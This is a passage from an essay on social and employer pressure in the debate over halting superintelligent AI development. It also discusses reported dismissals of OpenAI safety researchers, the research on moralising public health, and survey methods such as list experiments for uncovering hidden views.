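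Ball also said that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are, so his opposition is partly about facts as well as practicality, which does not suggest indifference. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, calls Ball a "Worthy Opponent" who wants good outcomes. But when Shapira mentioned Elmore's dispute with Ball, Elmore said that "the emperor knows he's not wearing clothes", apparently meaning that Ball does not believe his own case.

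### Pressure from the other side

People who want to slow or stop AI face similar accusations. Trump called their warnings a hoax, and *National Review*'s editors suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to protect themselves from newcomers. Elmore makes a version of this charge when she calls Mowshowitz's work "the definition of regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation.

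A scheme for profit cannot explain most of the concern about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career in universities, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Even so, a sincere executive can propose a rule that happens to hurt smaller competitors, so legislators should examine what a rule would do, whether or not they trust the person proposing it.

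Employees can lose their jobs as well as their reputations. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that they disputed this, and Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

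Whichever account is right, colleagues who believe the researchers' version have a reason to keep quiet. Their silence would hide worries about AI, while Elmore's criticism is more likely to discourage people from voicing doubts about a halt. Pressure from an employer is also stronger than pressure from a campaigner, who usually cannot end someone's income. Still, fear had not stopped 1,224 employees from signing July's public appeal about the pace of development. That appeal did not ask for a halt, which may be riskier for an employee to support.

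### Whether moral pressure is justified

Campaigners can reply that moral pressure has often changed behaviour for the better. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* reports that fewer people smoked as more people came to see smoking as wrong. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that campaigns can overcome public apathy and start debates about neglected problems, and their examples of availability cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. If reformers had waited until nobody felt accused, change might have taken much longer.

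Pressure can also backfire. The same article on Covid notes that people who feel judged for being overweight or eating meat often refuse to change. An article in the Canadian Medical Association Journal cites studies that link shame to worse results in public health campaigns on HIV and obesity. Early in the pandemic, experts warned that ashamed people might hide an infection, although some doctors felt a duty to criticise those who openly broke the rules and endangered others. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, conclude that moralising health is sometimes useful but often harmful. They call it "mismoralization" when people treat something as a moral issue without good reason.

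The smoking example is a better argument for putting pressure on what people do than on what they say they believe. If campaigners persuade an engineer to leave a frontier company, the company loses an engineer, whatever that person believes. If they frighten a scientist into endorsing a halt, they get a signature but deprive everyone else of the scientist's honest opinion on whether the halt is wise.

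Supporters of the 2025 Statement have a particular reason not to mistake doubts about policy for indifference to risk, because their prohibition could not end without a scientific consensus. Scientists would therefore need to be able to disagree without losing their jobs or friends. The prohibition could last too long if those who thought development safe were afraid to say so, or end too soon if companies punished those who thought it dangerous.

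### How to find out what people believe

Ordinary polls do not measure how much opinion people hide. Mowshowitz reports that the Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64 per cent support for the Statement's position and 5 per cent for the status quo. Those figures show what members of the public tell a pollster, not whether AI researchers express the same views at work.

A better survey would randomly divide the staff of AI companies into two groups. Researchers would promise one group anonymity and tell the other that each answer would be published with the person's name. Suppose 45 per cent supported a halt anonymously, but only 20 per cent did so under their own names. About a quarter of the staff would then be hiding their views because of pressure. The same test in campaign groups might show the opposite, with 90 per cent supporting a halt by name and 75 per cent anonymously.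 Testing only one kind of organisation would be misleading, since people mostly want the approval of those around them.

Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. A *list experiment* avoids the problem. Half the participants see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, such as "Governments should halt the training of more capable AI models". If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 1.85 in the second, about 35 per cent of people agree with the fourth statement, and nobody can tell which people they are. The estimate is imprecise, though, and could easily be wrong by ten percentage points with 500 people in each group.

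Researchers should also ask survey participants separately how likely a catastrophe is, whether a halt would work, whether its drawbacks are acceptable and whether a better policy exists. The answers would show how many opponents of a halt fear AI, and would replace the invented figures in the example. Researchers could then ask whether participants would change their minds if China verifiably stopped as well. They could also ask participants to guess their colleagues' answers. If most employees privately supported a halt but thought most of their colleagues opposed it, publishing the results might be enough to change what they say in public.

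Researchers would also have to ask why an employee's private and public answers differed, because the employee might fear dismissal, want to avoid an argument, or believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to answer. The survey would still miss anyone whom social pressure had already persuaded, because that person's private and public views would agree. Researchers could detect some of these changes of view by questioning the same people every few months, starting before the next accident or dismissal.
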